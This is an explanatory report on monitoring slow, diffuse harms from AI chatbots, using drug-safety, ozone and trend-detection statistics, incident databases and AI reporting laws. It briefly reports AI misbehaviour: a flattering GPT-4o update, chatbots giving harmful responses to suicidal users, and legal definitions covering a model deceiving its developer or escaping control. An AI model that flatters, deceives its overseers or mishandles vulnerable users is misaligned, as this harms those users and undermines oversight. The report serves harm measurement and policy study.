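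Medical records provided similar evidence. In a 2005 study in *The Lancet*, David Graham of the FDA and colleagues examined about 1.4 million members of Kaiser Permanente, a health-care organisation in California. They compared 8,143 people who had developed serious coronary heart disease with similar people who had not. The odds of heart disease were 59% higher for people taking rofecoxib than for people taking celecoxib, a related drug, though the plausible range was wide, from 10% to 132%. They found no sign that naproxen protected people against it.

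Graham and colleagues estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They got this range by applying the risks in Merck's trials to all users, so it depends heavily on those risks. In an earlier memo to the FDA, Graham used the lower risks from the Kaiser records, with celecoxib as the comparison, and estimated about 28,000. Even that is over 2,000 times the dozen liver cases that led to bromfenac's withdrawal.

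Settling whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks required comparing people who took the drug with similar people who didn't, and counting every heart attack in both groups. More reports would not have settled it. Kaiser could make the comparison because it knew who had collected which prescription and who had later gone to hospital. No organisation has records of both who used a chatbot and who was later harmed.

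### How drug regulators compare reporting rates

Regulators know that doctors report only a fraction of side effects, and that nobody knows the fraction. One way round this is to compare shares of reports instead of counting them. The *proportional reporting ratio* is:

(share of reports about this drug that mention the problem) ÷ (share of reports about all other drugs that mention it)

Suppose a regulator has 2,000 reports about a new drug and 60 of them, or 3%, mention fainting. If 1% of reports about other drugs mention fainting, the ratio of the two shares is 3. If doctors report only one in twenty side effects, whatever the drug, the ratio stays the same because underreporting affects both shares equally. Evans, Waller and Davis, who described the method in 2001, suggested taking a closer look when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases and a statistical test makes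 chance an unlikely explanation.

The method works well for rare problems that a drug makes many times more common. In the insomnia example, the ratio would be about 1.02. Even rofecoxib, with the near-doubling that APPROVe found, would have had a ratio of about 1.9 if doctors had reported heart attacks as readily as everything else.

Unrelated complaints can also hide a problem. Suppose a chatbot company gets 1,000 complaints, and 50 of them, or 5%, are about sleep. The share for rival products is 2%, so the ratio is 2.5. If an outage then brings in 2,000 more complaints, the share about sleep falls to 1.7% and the ratio to 0.8, although just as many people are sleeping badly.

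If all chatbots keep people awake to the same degree, the ratio comparing one chatbot with the others is 1, however serious the harm is. A drug regulator can usually compare a painkiller with an antibiotic or a blood-pressure pill, but general-purpose chatbots are more alike, and most people who avoid one company's product use another's.

### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues try to make incident data more informative by estimating harm and exposure separately. An analyst first writes a monitoring question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which countable harm may follow, and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods and compares how fast each has grown.

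The estimates can come from an authoritative source, such as crash filings, or from a combination of partial sources. Failing both, experts can suggest a range. If their range spans more than a factor of 100, or they cannot agree, the analyst abstains and calls the question unclassifiable. Otherwise the two trends lead to one of four labels:

| Harm per unit of exposure | Exposure | Label | Suggested response |
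|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising or level | Escalating | Urgent attention |
| Falling or level | Rising | Mitigating | Close monitoring |
| Rising or level | Falling | Concentrating | Targeted measures |
| Falling | Falling or level | Receding | Continue the current strategy |

Their main example is the question of how many conversations each year, in 2024 and 2025, involved Americans seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and an AI system that encouraged these or failed to discourage them.

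The incident databases were little help. A search of the AI Incident Database (AIID) found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations they represented rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that described patterns rather than single conversations. Removing duplicates and general articles reduced the OECD monitor's eight matches for 2024 to one case and its 77 matches for 2025 to three.

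So the team combined other sources. It estimated that weekly US users of conversational AI rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. It took OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and assumed this held for every company and every month. From OpenAI's published test results, it estimated that ChatGPT's answers in such conversations were undesirable 60% of the time until July 2025, then 20%, and 8% from October.

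| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with such a response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The label is therefore "mitigating". It would be truthful for a newspaper with only the second row to report that harmful conversations had risen by two thirds, and for a company with only the third to report that its product had become much safer.

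Mengesha and colleagues assume that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. Their simulation with these margins gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%.

The result also relies heavily on OpenAI. Because the 0.15% never changes, all the growth in exposure comes from the number of users, and all the improvement comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models. Those tests used unusually hard conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The improvement is real only if the models also got better at ordinary conversations and other services, including the character apps popular with teenagers, improved similarly.

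Comparing two years has an advantage over relying on a single count, because the trend is still correct if a database catches the same share of cases in both years, say 1%. A documentary or lawsuit that doubled the number of reports would change that share and distort the trend.

The framework can also miss slow, diffuse harms because Mengesha and colleagues treat a change of less than about 5% as flat, and a flat trend counts towards "unclassifiable". A 2% rise in insomnia would count as flat even if the analyst had perfect data and counted all 20,000 extra cases. The 5% band protects against false alarms. Narrowing it is easy, but the estimates would then have to be far more accurate than a factor of two. Someone also has to think of a possible harm before looking for it, since Mengesha and colleagues say their method will not find new ways in which AI does harm. They add that surveys and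 company data are needed for harms too private or diffuse for anyone to report.

### Collecting individual complaints

A broader reporting system would include experiences that never reach a newspaper. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that anyone affected by a particular AI system should be able to report a bad experience with it. The organisation in charge would look for patterns across the reports and act on what it found. It could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. They know of no such public scheme in mainstream use for AI.

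Combining reports can reveal patterns that no single person could see. In an invented version of one of their examples, 200 people complain that a bank's software unfairly refused them a loan. Eighty of them belong to a group that makes up 15% of applicants, so an even spread would have produced 30. This excess doesn't prove discrimination, because that group may be more willing to complain, but it is a good reason to examine the software.

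Their model is partly VAERS, the American system for reporting health problems after vaccination. VAERS helped reveal that some COVID-19 vaccines occasionally cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart that is rare in healthy young people. It would have had much more trouble detecting a vaccine that made ordinary heart attacks 2% more common in people over 70.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* argues that companies may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, and that finding them depends entirely on reports from the people affected. That is true of some harms, such as a bank's refusal of a loan, which the applicant knows about. But people report only when they feel that something has gone wrong, so a satisfied user who has slowly lost a skill won't report it.

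Social media already works as an informal channel for complaints. Dai and colleagues give the example of the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, when people posted so many screenshots that OpenAI noticed. But the flattery affected almost everyone and was often funny. Posts about a dull fault that harms a small group won't spread. Researchers can still learn from less dramatic posts by reading them in bulk. In an earlier study of a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, Dai and colleagues found that posts about therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, and that someone could have seen this almost as it happened. The researchers could not tell from the posts how common such use was or what had caused the growth.

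### Reading 5.7 million Reddit posts

Rowe and colleagues, most of them at Google, automated this kind of reading. They collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, dated January 2025 to June 2026, and used a language model to pick out about 575,000 that described harm from AI. The model summarised each post, extracted short descriptions of the problems, and merged these into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, without starting from an existing list.

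Because of this, the team found harms that expert lists tend to leave out. About 8,500 posts expressed grief over an AI companion that a company had changed or withdrawn. These posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o, and in February 2026, when it retired the model for good. The peaks appeared within days, while complaints about exaggerated claims for AI, many from people whose managers had imposed it on them, took up a steadily larger share of posts over the 18 months. One subcategory covers addiction, dependency and over-reliance.

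Two researchers checked 50 posts that the software had accepted and 50 that it had rejected, and agreed with 35 of the acceptances and 49 of the rejections. Rowe and colleagues report from this that the software found 97% of relevant posts, but the real figure is probably lower, because it rejected far more posts than it accepted. If one rejection in 50 is wrong across the whole collection, the software missed around 100,000 relevant posts and found about 80%. Both estimates are uncertain because they depend on a single wrong rejection in the sample.

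The growth in complaints may also be overstated. The team chose the 1,000 forums with the highest share of AI complaints in May and June 2026, then collected their older posts. Forums chosen because they had many complaints at the end of a period will tend to show complaints rising towards the end. This selection is less likely to distort the shares of different complaints than the totals, but it could affect both.

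Reddit's users are also younger, more often male, more often American and better educated than most people. Over 70% of the posts were about harm to the writer. Rowe and colleagues' categories fully covered 13 of the 24 AI risks on an expert list, partly covered eight and missed three, including the concentration of power. Some posts described such risks, but too few to form a category. General user frustration accounted for 45% of posts, much of it about routine faults.

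To keep out irrelevant complaints, the team told the model to exclude any post that didn't explicitly mention an AI tool. The rule is sensible, but it creates the most serious gap for slow, diffuse harms. Most of the 20,000 people kept awake by the invented chatbot would post about insomnia without mentioning it, if they posted at all. The method finds harms that people already connect with AI, and finds them much sooner than a newspaper would.

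### What companies must report by law

Since 2024, lawmakers have begun to require incident reports from AI companies. In early December 2026 the main duties were these:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | High-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
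| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | Applies now |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

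Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so in practice the Article 73 duty to report serious incidents has little to apply to until those rules take effect. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, puts the delay at 16 months for most high-risk uses and 12 months for products.

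Article 55 already requires providers of the largest general-purpose models to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, as Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

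The American laws are narrower. California counts only four things as critical safety incidents: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. New York adopted the same definition. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that fines there run up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations, and that a similar Illinois law starts in 2027.

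The New York law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the model must also contribute to the harm in a particular way, such as by helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping control. The 20,000 extra cases of insomnia are 400 times the threshold of 50. Even if each counted as a serious injury, the company would not have to report them, because they didn't happen in a single incident and the chatbot only talked to people.

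The European definition is broader but still depends on an identifiable event. Emotional dependence would count if it led to a suicide that someone could connect to the chatbot, but fading skills, converging ideas and weaker journalism would not. Some job-related harms would count, though not an employer's decision to stop hiring beginners because a chatbot does their work. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software as high-risk, so from December 2027 a provider whose program illegally turned away older applicants would have an incident to report once somebody noticed.

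These laws also add little to the public record. New York exempts the reports from its public records law, California does not require publication, and Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement that European authorities combine the reports or share them with the public. Secrecy makes some sense for a stolen model or an unrepaired security hole, but it prevents outside researchers from calculating reporting rates or comparing companies, as they can with drug side effects.

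*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by the state's own advisers, recommended broader reporting systems that would cover harm that arises in practice once people use AI widely. It noted that lawmakers could set thresholds by the number of users as well as by computing power. A reporting duty based on the number of users would at least apply to a mildly harmful chatbot with 100 million users, but the company could report the extra insomnia only if somebody had measured how its users sleep.

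## How long does it take to detect a slow trend?

Monthly measurements of how well a chatbot's users sleep, or how well a profession works without AI, won't show a slow decline at first, because the figures also rise and fall for other reasons. In *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998) worked out how many years of monthly data it takes to tell a slow trend from this noise. They had ozone and ultraviolet light in mind, but the statistics apply to any regular series.

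### The formula

The reasoning has five steps.

1. An analyst fits a straight line to the readings. Its slope is only an estimate, and the typical size of its error is the *standard error*. If each month's noise is unrelated to the last, the standard error is the noise divided by the square root of the readings' summed squared distances from the middle of the period. With *n* years of monthly data there are 12*n* readings, and their average squared distance is *n*²/12, so the sum is *n*³ and the standard error is noise ÷ *n*^(3/2). Doubling the length of the record makes it 2.8 times smaller.
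2. In practice a high month tends to follow a high month. Such runs look like short trends, so the standard error grows by a factor of √((1 + φ) ÷ (1 − φ)), where φ measures how strongly one month resembles the next.
3. The analyst accepts a trend as real if the slope is more than two standard errors from zero. When there is no trend, chance produces such a slope only about 5% of the time, which is what "95% confidence" means here.
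4. If the true trend were exactly two standard errors, half of all estimates would fall short of the mark. For a 90% probability of passing, the true trend has to be another 1.3 standard errors larger, or 3.3 in all.
5. Setting the trend equal to 3.3 standard errors and solving for the number of years gives the formula:

n* = [(3.3 × σ ÷ ω) × √((1 + φ) ÷ (1 − φ))]^(2/3)

- n* is the number of years of monthly data needed.
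- σ is the noise, the standard deviation of the monthly readings around the trend after the analyst has removed seasonal patterns.
- ω is the trend per year, in the same units as the noise.
- φ is the autocorrelation, the correlation between one month's noise and the next month's. At 0 the months are unrelated.

Weatherhead and colleagues give the example of a trend of 5% per decade, or 0.5% a year, with noise of 10% and an autocorrelation φ of 0.5. The bracket comes to 3.3 × 20 × 1.73, or about 114, which gives a detection time of about 23 years. An analyst who ignored the autocorrelation would expect to need only 16 years, and might mistake a run of high months for a trend.

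### Accuracy that falls 1% a year

The figures in this example are invented. A professional body tests a sample of bookkeepers every month on accounts they must check without AI. Their accuracy falls by 1% a year. Some tests are harder than others and different people turn up, which produces noise of 4%. The value of φ is 0.3.

3.3 × 4 × 1.36 ≈ 18, and 18^(2/3) ≈ 6.9 years

The formula is an approximation, and the more exact table in the 1998 paper gives 6.8 years. Scientists once predicted an ozone loss of 1% per decade, which would take about 32 years to detect with the same noise and φ.

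Averaging several sites shortens the wait. If their noise is independent, four sites have half the noise of one, and 16 have a quarter.

| Sites averaged | Noise in the average | Years to detect the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 6.8 |
| 4 | 2% | 4.3 |
| 16 | 1% | 2.7 |

Extra sites give diminishing returns, because the wait shrinks with the cube root of their number. Halving it takes eight times as many.

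These waits give the analyst a 90% chance of detecting the decline. The chance is much lower before then, only about 15% after three years at a single site. A headline in year three announcing "no significant fall in bookkeepers' skills" would be accurate, but it would be almost no evidence that their skills had held steady.

The estimated wait is rough because φ is hard to measure from a short record. For ozone above Tateno in Japan, the formula gives 13.6 years to detect a trend of 0.3% a year. Weatherhead and colleagues calculate that if φ had been estimated from two years of data, the plausible range would be 9 to 20 years. For the bookkeepers, estimating φ from two years of earlier data would give a range of about 5 to 10 years.

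All this assumes that the sites' errors are independent. Suppose every site uses the same monthly test, and changes in its difficulty from month to month add 2% of shared noise to all the sites' results. If each site's total noise is still 4%, averaging 16 sites reduces it to only about 2.2%, and the wait is 4.6 years instead of 2.7. Even with a thousand sites, the wait would be at least 4.3 years.

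Shared drift is worse than shared noise. If the tests get 1% easier each year while skills decline at the same rate, scores stay level at every site, and no number of sites or years will reveal the decline. The University of Reading makes the same point about satellite records of sea temperature, where highly correlated errors are the main concern for measuring long-term change. Averaging removes random errors in individual pixels but not an error common to all of them. Sixteen sites that buy their test from one supplier therefore give much less protection than their number suggests, whoever runs them.

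The choice of what to measure, and where, can matter as much as the number of sites. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that detecting a 5% per decade trend in ozone near the ground would take 12 years at Cape Grim in Tasmania and 56 years in Samoa. Someone planning to monitor AI's effects could do the same calculation with old exam results or sickness records before choosing what to measure, and start with the outcomes that are naturally steady. But a steady outcome is no use if AI hardly affects it. Monitors in Tucson would detect a given percentage change in ultraviolet light sooner than monitors in Detroit, but scientists expected a larger change in Detroit, so it was the better place to look.

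### Sudden jumps in the data

Long records rarely come from one unchanged instrument. When a station replaces its sensor, all later readings may be slightly higher or lower, a change statisticians call a *level shift*. An analyst who knows the date of the shift but not its size has to estimate the size from the same data as the trend. The two are easy to confuse, since a fall of 4% over several years could be a gradual decline, a single drop halfway through, or both.

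A jump is hardest to distinguish from a trend when it comes in the middle of the record. A jump there doubles the standard error of the slope, which multiplies the wait by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. For the bookkeepers, the wait grows from 6.8 years to nearly 11. A jump a quarter of the way through the record lengthens the wait by about a third.

Ignoring the jump is more dangerous than allowing for it. Suppose the bookkeepers' accuracy falls 1% a year for six years, and after three years a new edition of the test raises scores by 4%. A straight line fitted to all six years would be flat, hiding the decline. A jump can also create an apparent trend. A straight line fitted to ultraviolet readings from Albuquerque fell 0.85% a year, four times its standard error. When Weatherhead and colleagues allowed for a drop of about 9% in September 1986, whose cause they did not know, the decline disappeared.

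Gradual changes in record-keeping can mislead too. The Vaccine Safety Datalink is an American system that links the vaccination and medical records of over nine million people. When its developers first tried it on old data, an older whooping-cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the reverse of what trials had found. Davis (2013) explains in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* that the health plans had probably become better at recording seizures over the same years. The expected result appeared only after the team controlled for that trend.

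Measurements can jump for two reasons that look identical on a graph. Updating a chatbot may change how people behave, while updating the monitor, the software that reads the conversations, changes only the measurements. An analyst should estimate and remove a jump caused by the monitor, but removing one caused by the chatbot could remove the harm itself. If ten chatbot updates each reduce users' skill at some task by half a per cent, and the analyst allows for a separate jump at each, the fitted trend will be zero. Companies should therefore record the date of every change to the chatbot or the monitor, and avoid changing both in the same month, because analysts could not separate the effects afterwards.

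Running the old and new monitors side by side shortens the time needed to detect a trend. In one calculation by Weatherhead and colleagues, a jump halfway through a ten-year record made the standard error of the trend estimate 1.8 times as large. With good information about the size of the jump, which an overlap provides, the standard error was 1.2 times as large.

The length of overlap needed depends on the fault. Weatherhead, Harder and colleagues (2017), in *How long do satellites need to overlap?*, studied two instruments that measure ultraviolet sunlight from space. Measuring a constant difference between them to within 1% took about five months of overlap. Measuring a drift to within 0.1% a year took two and a half years, and a single unexpected jump during the overlap could make that 50% longer. They suggest keeping the uncertainty in a monitor's drift below half the trend it has to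 detect, which for the bookkeepers' test means 0.5% a year. They also caution that two instruments can agree because both are drifting in the same way.

Overlaps are easier for AI monitors than for satellites. A company can run both versions of its monitoring software on the same stored conversations in an afternoon. The professional body could give both editions of its test to the same bookkeepers. If one person's two scores typically differ by 10 points in either direction, testing 400 people would give the average difference between editions to within about half a point.

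### A running total instead of a fixed limit

NASA's limit of 180 DU tested each ozone reading by itself, and so do most automatic alarms. A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* traces the idea to a 1954 paper by Page, and factories used such charts long before hospitals did. After each reading, the software calculates:

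new total = old total + z − k, or zero if the result is negative

Here z is the reading's distance above the baseline average, in standard deviations. The allowance k stops ordinary noise from building up, and is usually half the shift the analyst wants to catch. An alarm goes off when the total passes a limit h. To look for a fall, the analyst reverses the sign of z.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* tries this on 15 computer-generated numbers. The baseline average is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, so a conventional limit of three standard deviations allows anything from 35 to 65. The first seven numbers come from the baseline. From the eighth, the true average is about 6.5 higher. With k at 0.5 and h at 5, the chart runs like this:

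| Reading | Value | z | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 (alarm) |

The fixed limit never sets off an alarm, because the highest of the 15 readings is 60.7. The CUSUM sets one off at the twelfth reading, five readings after the change began.

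On average, a fixed limit needs about 44 readings to catch a shift of one standard deviation, and this CUSUM needs about 10. With monthly data, that is more than three and a half years for the fixed limit and about ten months for the CUSUM. The CUSUM also gives fewer false alarms, one every 465 readings instead of one every 370. The fixed limit is slightly faster at catching a sudden jump of three standard deviations, taking 2.0 readings compared with 2.6, so running both makes sense.

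A gradual decline takes longer to detect than a sudden shift. The bookkeepers' scores fall by a quarter of a standard deviation a year, so two years pass before the decline exceeds the allowance. If the noise canceled out, the total would pass the limit of 5 after 46 months. That is sooner than the 6.8 years needed to detect the decline by fitting a line, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the CUSUM assumes the baseline average is known. The limit of 5 also assumes that months are unrelated. With φ at 0.3, the CUSUM would give more false alarms, and the analyst would have to raise the limit. She must also keep the baseline fixed, or it would fall along with the scores and the total might never build up.

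### False alarms from watching many outcomes

Nobody knows beforehand which harm will appear, so a sensible monitor covers many outcomes, at the price of more false alarms.

English hospitals show what this means in practice. Since 2007 Imperial College London has used CUSUM charts to look for unusually high death rates, and an early alert helped to trigger the investigation that found severe failings at Stafford Hospital. Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, describe the arithmetic. The system covers about 135 hospital organisations and 122 diagnoses and procedures. Its designers set each chart to give a false alarm with a probability of only 0.1% a year:

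135 × 122 × 0.001 ≈ 16.5 false alarms a year

Over about three years, chance could account for 49 of the 255 alerts, or 19%. That share is tolerable when a human can review each alert, but it is this low only because the limit on each chart is so strict.

Chance can also make a response look successful. Hospitals averaged 3.8 deaths a month in the affected group during the three months up to an alert and 2.5 in the next three, even though the alert letter took about three months to arrive. Cecil and colleagues suggest that some hospitals had already noticed the problem, but part of the fall may be *regression to the mean*. When an unlucky run sets off an alarm, the next few months will probably be more ordinary whatever anyone does. An AI company that changed its product after an alarm could easily credit the change for an improvement that would have happened anyway.

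Stricter limits lengthen the wait. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 200 outcomes at 5%, each slope would have to be about 3.7 standard errors from zero instead of two. The 3.3 in the formula becomes about 4.9, and the wait for the bookkeepers rises from 6.8 years to about nine. It is usually better to name a few main outcomes in advance and test those at the ordinary level. Trends in the other outcomes can serve as leads to check on new data. If there were ten false leads, a second test at 95% confidence would let through an average of 0.5.

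Testing the same outcome repeatedly also produces more false alarms. An analyst who tests a growing record ten times at the 5% level, stopping at the first significant result, has about a 19% chance of a false alarm. Vaccine researchers handle this with MaxSPRT, a method the FDA often uses, according to *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*. They set the total false-alarm rate and the maximum length of the study in advance, and the method requires stronger evidence at each look than it would for a single test. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that such methods assume earlier data will not change. Wikimedia's page-view data violated that assumption when the foundation reclassified months of traffic as bots.

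These corrections deal only with chance. Li, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods*, looked for other kinds of error by testing 93 health outcomes that vaccines could not plausibly cause. A sound method should have flagged about 5% of them. Comparing rates after vaccination with rates from earlier years flagged between 20% and 100%, depending on the vaccine and the database. Adjusting the method until it gave the right number of false alarms also made it miss more of the effects that the team had simulated. An AI monitor could be checked the same way. If it linked chatbots to outcomes they could not plausibly cause, such as appendicitis, its warnings about insomnia would deserve little trust.

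### Does AI change too fast for any of this?

Chatbots may go through a dozen generations during a bookkeeping test that needs seven years. According to the University of Cambridge, Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias argue in *Science* that research on digital harms is stuck in a "failing cycle" because technology moves faster than the methods for studying it. The delay is large even for short studies. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues of 5,343 medical papers that named a particular AI model. The median model was 14.2 months old at publication, and newer releases were available for 94% of the papers.

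The objection is right about research on what a particular model does, but it has less force when researchers measure people. A bookkeeper who has used twelve chatbots in seven years still has one set of skills, and if all twelve did her checking for her, those skills would keep declining through every update. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), which audited 40 publications, makes a similar distinction. The newest model named in each publication was typically about nine months old, but a study's age alone does not show that its findings are no longer true. If a harm comes from one model's quirk, however, the quirk may disappear before anyone has measured a trend.

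The seven-year wait also assumes one noisy test, and a larger sample can shorten it. If individual bookkeepers' scores have a standard deviation of 20%, testing 25 people a month gives noise of 4%, and testing 400 gives 1%. If nothing else adds noise, the larger sample cuts the wait from 6.8 years to 2.7.

Monitoring the people who should be most affected helps even more, because detection time depends more on the size of the trend than on the number of people monitored. If the heaviest users lose 3% a year instead of 1%, the decline would be detectable in 3.3 years with the original 4% noise.

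Early indicators may change even sooner. Bookkeepers might start asking the chatbot about difficult accounts without trying them first, long before they lose the ability to do them. Somebody would have to check that this habit predicts lost skill, because otherwise a steady indicator could be falsely reassuring. Complaints appear even faster, but only for harms that people notice. Rowe and colleagues found that particular product releases led to surges of Reddit posts about privacy and security problems with AI agents.

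An analyst can also look for a predicted pattern instead of a single trend line. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) used models to predict how the recovery should vary by month and height, then searched satellite data for that pattern. Wang told Cosmos that it took 15 years of observations to reach 95% confidence. For AI, the prediction might be that skills fade most in the tasks people hand over most often. Searching for a pattern uses more of the data than taking an average does, but someone has to predict the pattern correctly first.

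Vaccine monitoring suggests how fast detection can be under good conditions. Li, Lai and colleagues found that simulated harms became detectable within one or two months for vaccines that many people took at once, and within nine months for those with slower uptake. The simulated harms raised the risk by at least half and appeared within 28 days of the injection. AI has also spread quickly, but a slow, diffuse harm would raise the risk by less and take longer to appear.

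The formula also works in reverse, to show the smallest yearly decline that a monitor has a 90% chance of detecting. These figures again use φ of 0.3:

| Length of record | Noise 4% | Noise 2% | Noise 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6.4% a year | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 5 years | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 10 years | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Some harms can't be detected quickly, however large the budget. If relying on chatbots at the age of eight affects how well people reason at 25, researchers who start with eight-year-olds today will have to wait 17 years to measure the effect, even if they test a million children instead of a thousand. An early indicator measured at ten might help, but nobody could confirm that it predicts reasoning at 25 until those children reached that age.

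Other changes are too small to detect against the baseline. In the sleeping-pill example, the share of adults with a first prescription rises from 1.00% to 1.01%. Suppose a typical year differs from the average by 0.015 percentage points. Ten years of data from before chatbots would then give the old average only to within 0.015 ÷ √10, or about 0.005 points. The rise is about twice that uncertainty, but it would have to be 3.3 times as large as the uncertainty for a 90% chance of detection. Another century of data would not be enough, because it would not make the old average any more precise. The national figures alone would therefore probably never reveal those 100,000 extra prescriptions a year, and finding them would require comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't.

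## How can a change be traced to AI when nearly everyone is exposed?

In August 1987, 160 scientists, engineers and technicians gathered in Punta Arenas, in southern Chile, as Zurer reported in *Complex Mission Set To Probe Origins of Antarctic Ozone Hole*. By then nobody doubted that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning every spring. They planned to fly aircraft into the thinned layer to find out why.

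### Three explanations and one aircraft

NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, sorts the theories of the time into two broad classes, those that blamed chemistry and those that blamed a change in the movement of air. The best-known chemical theory involved chlorine from CFCs. A chlorine atom destroys ozone by taking one of its oxygen atoms:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

Chlorine monoxide (ClO) forms when chlorine attacks ozone, so a high level of it is a sign that this is happening. Ordinary chemistry predicted very little at the heights where most of the ozone was disappearing, because nearly all the chlorine there should have been in stable compounds. According to NASA's *AAOE Science Overview*, the chlorine theories therefore required a mechanism that kept chlorine monoxide far above its normal level. Most relied on the thin clouds that form in the polar stratosphere in winter. Reactions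 on cloud particles might free the chlorine, or the clouds might remove the nitrogen compounds that would otherwise bind it again.

Each explanation predicted different gases in the thinned air:

| Explanation | How the ozone would thin | What an aircraft should find there |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine from CFCs | Chlorine destroys it | A lot of chlorine monoxide and few nitrogen oxides |
| A change in circulation | Ozone-poor air rises from below | A lot of nitrous oxide, which comes from the ground, and ordinary chlorine monoxide |
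| Solar activity | Nitrogen oxides sink from high altitude and destroy it | A lot of nitrogen oxides |

The main aircraft was an ER-2, a research version of the U-2 spy plane. Tuck (2017), in *The Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment 30 years on*, recalls that the plane carried instruments to measure all of these gases and ozone.

Graphs from NOAA show that on 23 August, chlorine monoxide rose sharply once the aircraft was south of 65°S, while ozone stayed level. By 16 September, ozone was low wherever chlorine monoxide was high, and vice versa. *Ozone destruction by chlorine radicals within the Antarctic vortex* (Anderson, Brune and Proffitt, 1989) puts chlorine monoxide in the disturbed region at about 800 parts per trillion in late August, when only about 15% of the ozone there had been lost.

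The August flight was essential because it found polar air that already had elevated chlorine monoxide but still had most of its ozone. The ozone disappeared over the following weeks, as sunlight returned. If the ER-2 had flown only in September, a sceptic could have argued that polar air simply has more chlorine monoxide and less ozone than other air, and that neither causes the other.

The other instruments measured little nitrous oxide and few nitrogen oxides in the thinned air, which was evidence against both rival theories. Anderson, Toohey and Brune concluded in *Science* in 1991 that the loss would not have happened without CFCs. Weather also contributed, because the reactions needed extreme cold and a ring of winds that kept the polar air from mixing with the air around it.

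### The shrinking comparison group

The ER-2 crossed unaffected air on its way south, so the scientists always had a comparison from the same day and instruments. Researchers who study chatbots have fewer and fewer unaffected people to compare against. To learn whether chatbots harm pupils' writing, for example, they would like to compare pupils who use one with similar pupils who don't.

As non-users become scarce, the comparison loses precision. If scores vary equally in both groups, the standard error of the difference between the averages is:

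σ × √(1 ÷ users + 1 ÷ non-users)

Here σ is the standard deviation of pupils' scores. With 950 users and 50 non-users, the standard error is 2.3 times as large as with 500 of each. To match the precision of an even split, a study would need more than five times as many pupils, and about 25 times as many if 99% of pupils used chatbots.

The remaining non-users are also unusual, and a larger sample won't fix that. Some have no internet at home, some have strict parents, and some already write so well that they see no need for help. Any difference between them and users will therefore partly reflect poverty, parenting and talent.

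AI use also affects people who don't use it. If a teacher stops setting essays because most of the class would have a chatbot write them, the one pupil who doesn't use a chatbot gets less practice too. Users and non-users both get worse at writing, so comparing them shows no difference.

Researchers have several ways round these problems, though most of them work only if somebody prepares before nearly everyone uses AI.

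### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

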